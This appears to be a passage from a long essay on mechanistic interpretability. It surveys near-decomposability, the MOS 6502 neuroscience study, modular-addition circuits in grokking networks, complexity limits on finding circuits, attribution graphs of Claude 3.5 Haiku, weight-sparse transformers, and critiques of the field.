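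Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr, their tool for turning source code into transformer weights. They treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

### Near-decomposability

Even without source code, a system is much easier to explain if it can be divided into parts that can be studied separately. In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If temperatures start out uneven, they soon even out within each room but take days to even out across the whole building. We can therefore ignore the other rooms when predicting a cubicle's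 temperature in the short run, and need only the average temperature of each to predict it in the long run.

Herbert Simon argued that evolution favours such systems, using a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker is interrupted. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time one of them adds a piece, Hora needs about 1,170 attempts to add a piece for every finished watch, and Tempus needs about 2.3 million. By the same reasoning, a complex organism is more likely to evolve if its components are stable by themselves.

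This argument does not carry over well to training. Engineers can save a half-trained network's weights and continue later, so an interruption doesn't destroy the progress made. Gradient descent also adjusts all the weights together instead of finishing one component before starting the next. And a transformer's architecture doesn't keep groups of variables apart as Tracr does, since every layer can read whatever the earlier layers wrote.

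Training often puts some pressure on a network to become nearly decomposable. Many training recipes include weight decay, which constantly pulls every weight towards zero, so connections that do not help reduce the error tend to weaken. Whether this pressure is enough is an empirical question. The small story-writing model, in which the average unit mixed several features, is far less decomposable than Herbert Simon's example of insulated rooms.

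Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain as it can a microprocessor. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that strong modularity could make real brains easier to understand than artificial networks.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

A designed system's hierarchy can be hard to see without the plans. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The 6502 and a close variant, the 6507, were the processors in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing of a chip, photographed the silicon and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections. The resulting simulation can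 run the original games and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering every transistor and wire.

An engineer can explain briefly how the chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next one. An instruction might add the contents of two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The adding circuit contains one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to this explanation.

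They treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They removed single transistors and checked whether each game still started. Removal made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one or two games for the remaining 385. A researcher who reasoned as people often do about brain damage might mistakenly conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because removing it stops only that game.

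No transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. The game is a list of instructions in memory, which the chip carries out as it would any other program. A transistor that only one game needs does some small job, such as part of an addition, that the other two games happen not to require while they start. The unit r(−b) in network A looks idle on the input (7, 2) for much the same reason.

The other methods did little better. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, just as some neurons in the visual system respond to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in recordings of brains, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring how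 regions influence one another correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results, but in the data from Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but identifying them reveals little about how the chip works.

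None of the analyses uncovered the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, or the hierarchy from transistors to adders, even though the data were complete and a short, accurate account certainly existed. So if researchers study a trained network for years without finding a short account, their failure is only weak evidence that no such account exists.

The study leaves open that other experiments might have revealed the design. Jonas and Kording think that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum, and that a person who guessed the right structure could test it fairly easily. They also did not try the kind of swap that researchers now use on networks. A good test of whether a register holds a number would be to copy its contents from one run into another and check whether the chip's next sum changes accordingly.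 But somebody would first have to think of registers, much as Bushnaq's 17th-century scholar would have to think of a combustion engine.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

A small team designed the MOS 6502 over a few years, so a short account of it was bound to exist. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that one exists for networks trained on complicated tasks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success, and the rules any book leaves out still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording expect a network that plays Go well to be about as complex as the game.

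They also stress that there are about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games of Go, assuming some 800 moves with 100 possibilities for each. But the number of possible games is weak evidence of how long the rules for good play must be. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 10,000, and whoever takes the last match wins. There are more than 10²⁶⁰⁰ ways to play this game, yet a player needs only one rule, which is to leave a multiple of four matches whenever possible. The failure of the instruction books is better evidence that the rules for playing Go well must be long.

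Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network that matches human performance must, like a person, store many unrelated facts about the world, and that nobody can compress these facts into something short. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns and children often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle, so they have to be stored. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects and know many such things about each.

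This argument is convincing about facts, but a system can use an incompressible mass of facts in a simple way. The rule for finding a book in a library, for example, fits on a card even though nobody could summarise the library's contents on one page. An explanation of a language model could similarly treat the facts about balloons stored in the model as data and describe only how the model retrieves and combines such data. It is less clear whether trained networks separate facts from procedures, because the same weights hold both.

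Some neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the temperature and pressure of a gas. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are all alike, can swap places without effect and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Weights are also unlike gas atoms, since swapping them can change a network's output. For example, if we swap the output weights of r(a−b) and r(−b) in network A, it returns −3 on (7, 2).

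Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility that someone will find a compact description. They imagine an "intermediate language" in which people could write a strong Go-playing network without training it. Bushnaq set himself almost the same test when he asked whether he could sketch a program that talks.

### Explaining the training recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording propose that, for now, researchers explain how a network is trained instead of how the trained network works. The published descriptions of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, give the source of the data, the architecture, the measure of error and the learning rule. Everything except the data fits into a few equations and a page or two of code. People who know this recipe can replicate the system, vary it and apply the same ideas to other problems. Someone with only the trained weights can do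 little except run the network on its original task. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

How a network was trained explains why it has an ability. A chatbot can write soup recipes because its training text contained many of them and gradient descent reduced its errors in predicting them. This explanation meets Woodward's standard, since we can say what would have happened if the text had contained nothing about cooking.

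A network's training task is much less useful for explaining a single answer than for explaining general patterns in its behavior. If a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, we could say that it learned to imitate medical writing, but that would be equally true if it had given the right dose. McCoy and colleagues used the training task to predict a pattern of mistakes, GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29. But their prediction concerned averages, so it does not explain what went wrong inside the network when it miscounted a particular list.

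The same training recipe can also produce different mechanisms, and it is a short explanation only because it leaves such details open. Networks A and B both make no errors, so a training run could end at either, depending on its random starting weights. Finding out what happens when a unit fails still requires examining the trained network. In principle, the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which network a run produces, but deriving the network from them means working through every step of training, which takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the network once over its whole training text.

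Biologists have long made a similar distinction. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts that pump blood, but a doctor treating an irregular heartbeat needs to know how that patient's heart conducts its signals.

### A mechanics of learning

Knowing how a network is trained does not give researchers a theory of what training will produce. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is now emerging, and suggest calling it "learning mechanics". They think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because researchers can measure every weight and every error during training.

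One of their five lines of evidence is that mathematicians can solve simplified cases exactly. The simplest possible case has one weight, w, which ought to become 2. If the error is (w − 2)² and the step size is 0.1, each step of gradient descent removes a fifth of the remaining gap. A weight that starts at 0 has a gap of

2 × 0.8ᵗ

after t steps, which is 0.21 after ten steps and 0.02 after twenty. The formula predicts the whole course of training without anyone having to run it. Real networks have no such formula, but researchers have solved cases with many layers and no rectifiers, and have found simple empirical laws for large networks, such as how the error falls as the network and its training data grow.

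Learning mechanics uses averages and coarse statistics. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. They say learning mechanics should not try to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. This narrower aim conflicts less with Lillicrap and Kording's objection to the gas analogy than it first appears. Lillicrap and Kording deny that a few coarse variables could amount to a working model of what a brain or network does, while Simon and colleagues want coarse variables to predict how training will go. Even a finished theory of this kind could explain why a network makes few mistakes without explaining a particular mistake.

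### A network that learned to add on a clock

Looking inside a network is worthwhile only if training produces something more orderly than a tangle of unrelated rules. The best-known evidence that it can comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around to 0 after 112, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

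The network turned out to add by means of trigonometry, which nobody had built into it. It represents each number as an angle, using the angle's sine and cosine. For a number a, the angle is wa, where w is a whole number of turns, k, divided by 113. To add two angles, it relies on the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb).

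An ordinary clock with k = 1 shows how the identities work. Three hours are a quarter turn, which has a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. For 3 + 3, the first identity gives a cosine of 0 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1, and the second gives a sine of 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. These values correspond to half a turn, or six o'clock.

The network then gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) × sin(wc).

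The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then either zero or a full 113 hours.

With k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and an answer one hour off would score 0.998. The network avoids this near-tie by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For an answer one hour off, the five cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all five count equally, that answer scores about −2 and the right one scores 5.

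Several kinds of evidence support this account. A sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70%. The network is also close to the kind of system Herbert Simon described. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 respond almost entirely to one frequency and pass only that frequency on to the output. The network therefore divides into five groups that work in parallel and whose results add up.

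Studying the network's internals also helped explain its training. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed, but the trigonometric method was already forming. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. The explanations of the weights and the training supported each other, and neither would have been complete alone.

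### How later work corrected the account

Nanda and colleagues' account soon needed revision. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues named the method in that account the Clock and described a rival, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the clock face instead of multiplying sines and cosines. On an ordinary clock, the average of the points for 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and doubling that angle gives 8. Rectifiers can do this more easily than they can multiply. But the method fails when the points are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, because their average is at the centre and has no direction. Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes to the architecture determined which method a network learned.

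Yip and colleagues found how Pizza networks handle opposite points. For each main frequency, the networks also use one twice as high. Doubling the angles of 1 and 7 brings both points to 2 o'clock, so their average is as far from the centre as possible.

Two studies from 2025 question whether there were ever two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. They examined all the units with the same frequency together, rather than one unit at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these units formed the flat disc expected from averaging. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally from training. Most of their evidence concerns a clock with 59 hours.

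McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe all these networks as versions of a single, more abstract method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number within a certain range from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. The number of frequencies a network needs grows with the logarithm of the number of hours, so squaring the number of hours only doubles the number of frequencies.

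In the revised account, the network still turns numbers into angles at a few frequencies and scores the answers with cosines, but the explanation of how it combines the two angles has changed. Experts took almost three years to reach this account of a network that does one piece of school arithmetic, and they might revise it again. If the network had been compiled from source code, they could have settled the question in a minute by reading that code.

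The same line of work shows that researchers can give up too early on finding a tidy method if they analyse a network in the wrong variables. Networks that multiply on a clock face had seemed to use every possible frequency, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds only a few when it labels each number by its exponent as a power of a fixed number. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, the numbers 1 to 6 are all powers of 3: 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5 and 3⁶ = 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 is 5 more than 7. The new labels showed that the network was multiplying by adding exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also finds trigonometric addition in a quite different kind of network, an image generator.

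These results refute the idea that training never produces a compact algorithm. They are weaker evidence against Lillicrap and Kording's view, which allows that networks may be easy to describe where the world is simple. Mathematicians knew a short solution for adding on a clock long before anyone trained a network. Knowing about balloons has no such solution, and nobody knows of one for holding a conversation.

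### Abstractions that leak

Some interpretability researchers are more pessimistic about large networks. They accept that we can describe a network in terms of directions in its activations and simple functions of those directions. But they suspect that any coarser description will be badly leaky, meaning that details it is supposed to hide will keep affecting the result. They also think it is very hard to understand the whole network from such small pieces, just as a list of what each transistor does would not explain a computer.

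Simplified descriptions of designed systems can be wrong too. Most programming languages let people write code as if computers handled decimals exactly, yet adding 0.1 and 0.2 usually gives 0.30000000000000004. But engineers know what causes this error and how large it can get. With a trained network, researchers may notice that a description is wrong only when it leads to a wrong prediction.

Critics of the pessimistic view point out that we have useful descriptions of people, animals, companies and markets, although nobody designed people or animals and nobody can derive what they do from their smallest parts. The pessimists answer that these descriptions are also incomplete, since none of them predicts everything a person or a market will do. The pessimists are probably right by that standard, but hardly any science would meet it. Even the account in terms of directions and simple functions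 would fail it if a person had to use the account, because a person could follow it only by making rough approximations.

A more useful standard is whether a description predicts what a network will do in untested situations, especially dangerous ones. People can often predict each other's behavior this way without knowing anything about neurons. It is worth giving up some accuracy on ordinary inputs to get such predictions, but it matters which inputs the description gets wrong. For the modified network with the output r(a−b) + r(b), the description "it returns the larger number" is correct for every pair of positive numbers but wrong when both numbers are negative.

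## How far usable explanations of large models have been found

A description that predicts what a network will do in dangerous situations is useful only if someone can find it. Theorists have proved that part of this search is intractable in general, but experimenters have found partial explanations of several language models, including one in commercial use.

### The search for the smallest circuit

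Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked how much computation it takes to find a circuit. They studied plain rectifier networks that answer yes or no. One of their questions was whether, given a network, an input and a number u, some circuit of at most u units gives the same answer on that input as the whole network.

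The program that prints "yes" when network A's output is above 4 can give the right answer on some inputs with only one hidden unit. On (7, 2), r(a−b) supplies 5 by itself, and on (3, 5), r(b) does. If the circuit must meet the stricter requirement of agreeing with the network on every input, all three hidden units are necessary. Without r(−b), for example, the program would print "yes" for (−4, −9), although the larger number is −4.

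Three hidden units give only eight combinations to try, but 100 give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. A faster method could still exist, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that both questions are NP-hard. Computer scientists call a method tractable if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. No tractable method can answer an NP-hard question in every case unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe.

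The proof turns a famous hard problem into a question about circuits. The problem is to decide, from a list of party guests and who knows whom, whether there are k guests who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn each list into a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. If k is 4, the network has a sufficient circuit of at most 12 units exactly when four guests all know one another. That circuit contains the units for four guests, the units for six pairs who know each other, and the two extra units. Four people form only six pairs, so all four must know one another. A quick method for finding the smallest circuit would therefore also find the guests.

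Adolfi and colleagues proved that no tractable method can get arbitrarily close to the size of the smallest circuit, or always stay within a fixed number of units of it. Their theorems don't rule out a tractable method that always finds a circuit at most, say, ten times as large as the smallest one.

Having the complete low-level description lets researchers observe and change anything in a network. The results show that this access does not give them an efficient way to find what they are looking for.

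Still, the theorems are about the worst case and need not apply to the networks that people train. The hard networks in the proofs encode lists of guests. Delivery companies plan good routes every day, although finding the shortest route is also NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out tractable methods that go wrong in only a small number of cases, but they count cases over all possible networks, and training produces a small and unusual selection of these. They suggest that tractable methods will have to use extra knowledge about a network's structure or restrict its architecture. Nobody has proved that trained networks are easy cases, either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find circuits automatically and with provable guarantees.

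Researchers also don't need the smallest circuit. On (7, 2) the smallest circuit is r(a−b) alone, and someone who knew only that circuit would not know that the network ever uses b by itself.

### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

Even a perfect search would be useless if nobody could understand what it found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss this danger in terms of alien concepts, which matter to a model's computation but which no human could ever understand. A model may use many concepts that people lack, but people could learn most of them with effort, a good translation or the right tools.

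It is hard to tell whether a network's concept is alien or only unfamiliar. The workings of the networks that multiply on a clock face looked alien until somebody labelled the numbers by their exponents. A truly alien concept might be a property of Go positions that depends on thousands of conditions with no pattern among them. A person could check whether a position has the property, but would never see what those positions have in common.

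The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanations, as long as the intelligence belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field needs at least the weak form to be true, and that a convincing case against it should make researchers reconsider what they work on. They give no argument for either form, and ask others to define the terms and prove or refute the conjecture.

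They do offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are universal in the same way, and can explain any other mind of their class if they have enough time, notes and tools. But the clerk could simulate a model by doing 6,300 years of arithmetic and still be unable to explain it. The analogy supports the claim that people can follow any computation, but the principle requires that they can also understand it.

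The principle is also hard to refute. Until somebody defines the complexity class independently, defenders of the principle can claim that any baffling network lies outside the class. It is also unclear how to measure "most" in the weak form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variation explained, but an account that covers 99% of the variation in a model's answers could miss all the dangerous ones.

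For now, the best evidence on the principle is how much researchers have managed to explain.

### Attribution graphs of a commercial model

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing the steps a language model takes to produce a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

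Because single units respond to unrelated concepts, the researchers first train a substitute for the hidden units. For Haiku, it has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and contributes to the output of the hidden units there and in all later layers. Training the substitute means making this sum as small as possible:

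squared error in reproducing the hidden units' outputs + a penalty for active features.

People then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. One might be "Texas", for example, and another "say a capital".

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the hidden units with the features to make what they call a replacement model, which copies the original imperfectly. For Haiku, the normalised error in reproducing the hidden units' outputs was 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

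To study a single prompt, the researchers add error nodes that supply whatever the features miss. If the hidden units output 5 and the features supply only 4.6, an error node adds the remaining 0.4. The researchers also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much information flows between tokens, from the original model. The corrected replacement then reproduces the original's output exactly. This isn't evidence that the account is right, because the error nodes would make the outputs match even if the features were meaningless.

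The attribution graph for a prompt shows how the active features, the input tokens and the error nodes contribute to one another and to the output. The strength of each link is the activation at its start multiplied by a weight. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. Even a short prompt can have millions of links, so a program deletes the less influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how much of the input to the important nodes the graph still accounts for:

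| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

As with compact proofs, a shorter account leaves more out, and there is no rule for choosing the best length. The researchers usually accept something like the 55-node version, then group related features by hand and draw a simple diagram.

### From Dallas to Austin

The introductory example in Lindsey and colleagues is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or worked out the state and then its capital. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, and both of these groups activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, so the model apparently uses both methods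 at once.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and "say a capital" hardly changed, as the graph predicted. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they replaced the "Texas" features in the original run with these, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

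This resembles the swap between two runs of network A, and it is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. It is less strict than the swap because the researchers set the suppressed features to negative multiples of their normal values and chose how strongly to activate the new ones, rather than simply copying values from one run to the other. Replacing Texas with places that are not US states required a stronger intervention.

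Other graphs show that a model's methods can be untidy. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses some features that estimate the size of the sum and others that look up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which together give 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a set of heuristics rather than one coherent procedure. That fits the suspicion in Bushnaq's thread that transformers are mostly rules of thumb, though each of these rules is easy to understand.

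### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, so this does not mean that they can explain a quarter of what Haiku does. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their most consistent finding was "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

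The method also leaves out how attention patterns are computed. It copies the patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* to explain attention patterns by interactions between features. A team at OpenAI considers this progress but says the resulting explanations are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over many attention heads.

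A readable graph can also misdescribe the model's steps. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a version of the method with separate features for each layer finds "Copenhagen" features that activate a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds then keep reinforcing each other through the layers. The standard version combines the repeated features into single ones. This makes its graph shorter and clearer, but the graph leaves out the mutual reinforcement, if that really happens in the model.

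Ameisen and colleagues tested the match more generally by making the same small changes in the replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences then grew from layer to layer, so an explanation of neighbouring steps is more trustworthy than one of a long chain.

### Transformers trained to be readable

Researchers can train a model to be easier to explain instead of trying to explain a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each of a transformer's matrices to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has few connections. Adolfi and colleagues thought a tractable search might need this kind of restriction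 on architecture.

The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components that still performs well when every other component is fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. When the researchers removed a task's circuit and kept the rest of the model, the model performed much worse on that task.

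The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can follow all of it. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another unit's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines the type of closing mark.

A slightly harder task is to decide whether a list in the code ends with one closing bracket or two. The model has a detector for opening brackets, and it averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. If the average is high enough, it closes two brackets. Suppose the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the threshold is 0.15. These numbers are invented, but they show how the method works and how it can fail:

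| Text so far | Average | Brackets closed | Correct number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list, 1 opening bracket in 10 tokens | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| List within a list, 2 in 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Long list within a list, 2 in 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Simple list after a comment with stray brackets, 3 in 15 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |

Gao and colleagues used their account to predict both kinds of failure, and the complete model failed in both ways. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on very long lists. Someone with only a description of the behaviour, such as "it closes as many brackets as are open", would have predicted that the model would always answer correctly. This is perhaps the clearest case so far of people using an account of a language model to predict behaviour they had not yet observed.

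### What readability costs

Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, deleting more weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of remaining weights has simpler circuits and makes better predictions, but the team could not get far beyond tens of millions of remaining weights without losing readability. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones.

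The researchers also explained only a small share of the models' behaviour. The 20 tasks cover a tiny part of what even these models can do. The researchers chose three tasks that looked simple and interpreted only those circuits by hand, which took about a day each. Even the bracket account is incomplete. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components it omits have another 1,217. In the circuits for harder tasks, a concept was still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

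To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with mappings between the two models' activations. They changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and applied the corresponding change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

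*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights in such models can be explained individually. In an ordinary model, one weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The study applies two complementary checks to weights in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the surviving weights in the sparse models passed, a far larger share than in the ordinary ones.

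The study also counts the zeros, since a weight of zero has an obvious explanation, and concludes that a large fraction of all the weights is interpretable. That figure overstates the method's success. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about 99.9% of the weights are zero, so one could "explain" nearly all of them without learning anything. The nonzero weights are the ones that matter, and even a complete list of what each does would explain the model no better than a list of transistors explains the MOS 6502 microprocessor.

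In their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) judge that most research addresses only parts of the field's goal. Some projects locate features, some find circuits and others separate mixed-up concepts, but together they do not provide an understanding of whole networks. The 2026 studies of single weights and of crosscoder features do not change this. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

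### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think researchers should have expected this. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that the goal is probably out of reach. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, so the explanation would have to compress the model by a factor of a billion or more. If that were possible, they say, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same job. They also argue that a summary loses the unusual cases first, and that the risks often lie in those cases.

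They support this by comparing large models to the weather and to people. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the air, and psychologists do not add up the contributions of single neurons. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences played a part. A large model's decisions may also result from many small influences.

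The argument about size is convincing against a one-paragraph account of everything a model does, but few researchers hope for one. An explanation of one behaviour can be short even when the model is huge, just as the rule for finding a book can be short even when the library is large. A complete account also doesn't have to fit into one person's short-term memory. Doctors use a thousand-page physiology textbook, which contains about three million characters, a chapter at a time.

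Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture shows a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago. But a simple rule can still be hard to find. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses fits on one line, yet astronomers took many centuries to discover it. Similarly, the researcher who set a curve detector's weights by hand could do this only after studying a trained network.

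A short explanation of how a small sparse model counts brackets predicted exactly the unusual inputs on which the model fails, so short explanations can sometimes predict what a model does in unusual cases. But nobody has shown that explanations of large models can do the same for dangerous requests.

Several proposed explanations of neural networks have held up poorly under further testing. Saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of a picture that influenced a network, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, so the maps depended little on what those layers had learned. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that activated a unit of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used different texts. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months tracing one ability of Chinchilla, a model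 with 70 billion weights, but its account worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's conclusion that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent" was too harsh even when they wrote it, because they do not discuss the attribution graphs from two months earlier. Lindsey and colleagues say that where those graphs work, a trained person can identify the main mechanism in under ten minutes, though only after extensive preparation. But attractive explanations have often failed later tests, which is a good reason to distrust the newest ones until other people have tried to break them.

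### Working from the top down

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with high-level properties, as scientists do with other complex systems. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns across many units that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. They also note that models often keep most of their abilities after losing whole layers, which suggests that studying single components in isolation explains little.

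Representation engineers examine the inside of a network and intervene on it, which is what Barez and colleagues require of mechanistic interpretability. They disagree with mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly about how coarse the variables should be. Nobody has a list of the right coarse variables for language models like the one forecasters have for the weather. Forecasters can ignore molecules because they know that temperature, pressure and humidity are the right variables, and physicists can say how these relate to molecules.

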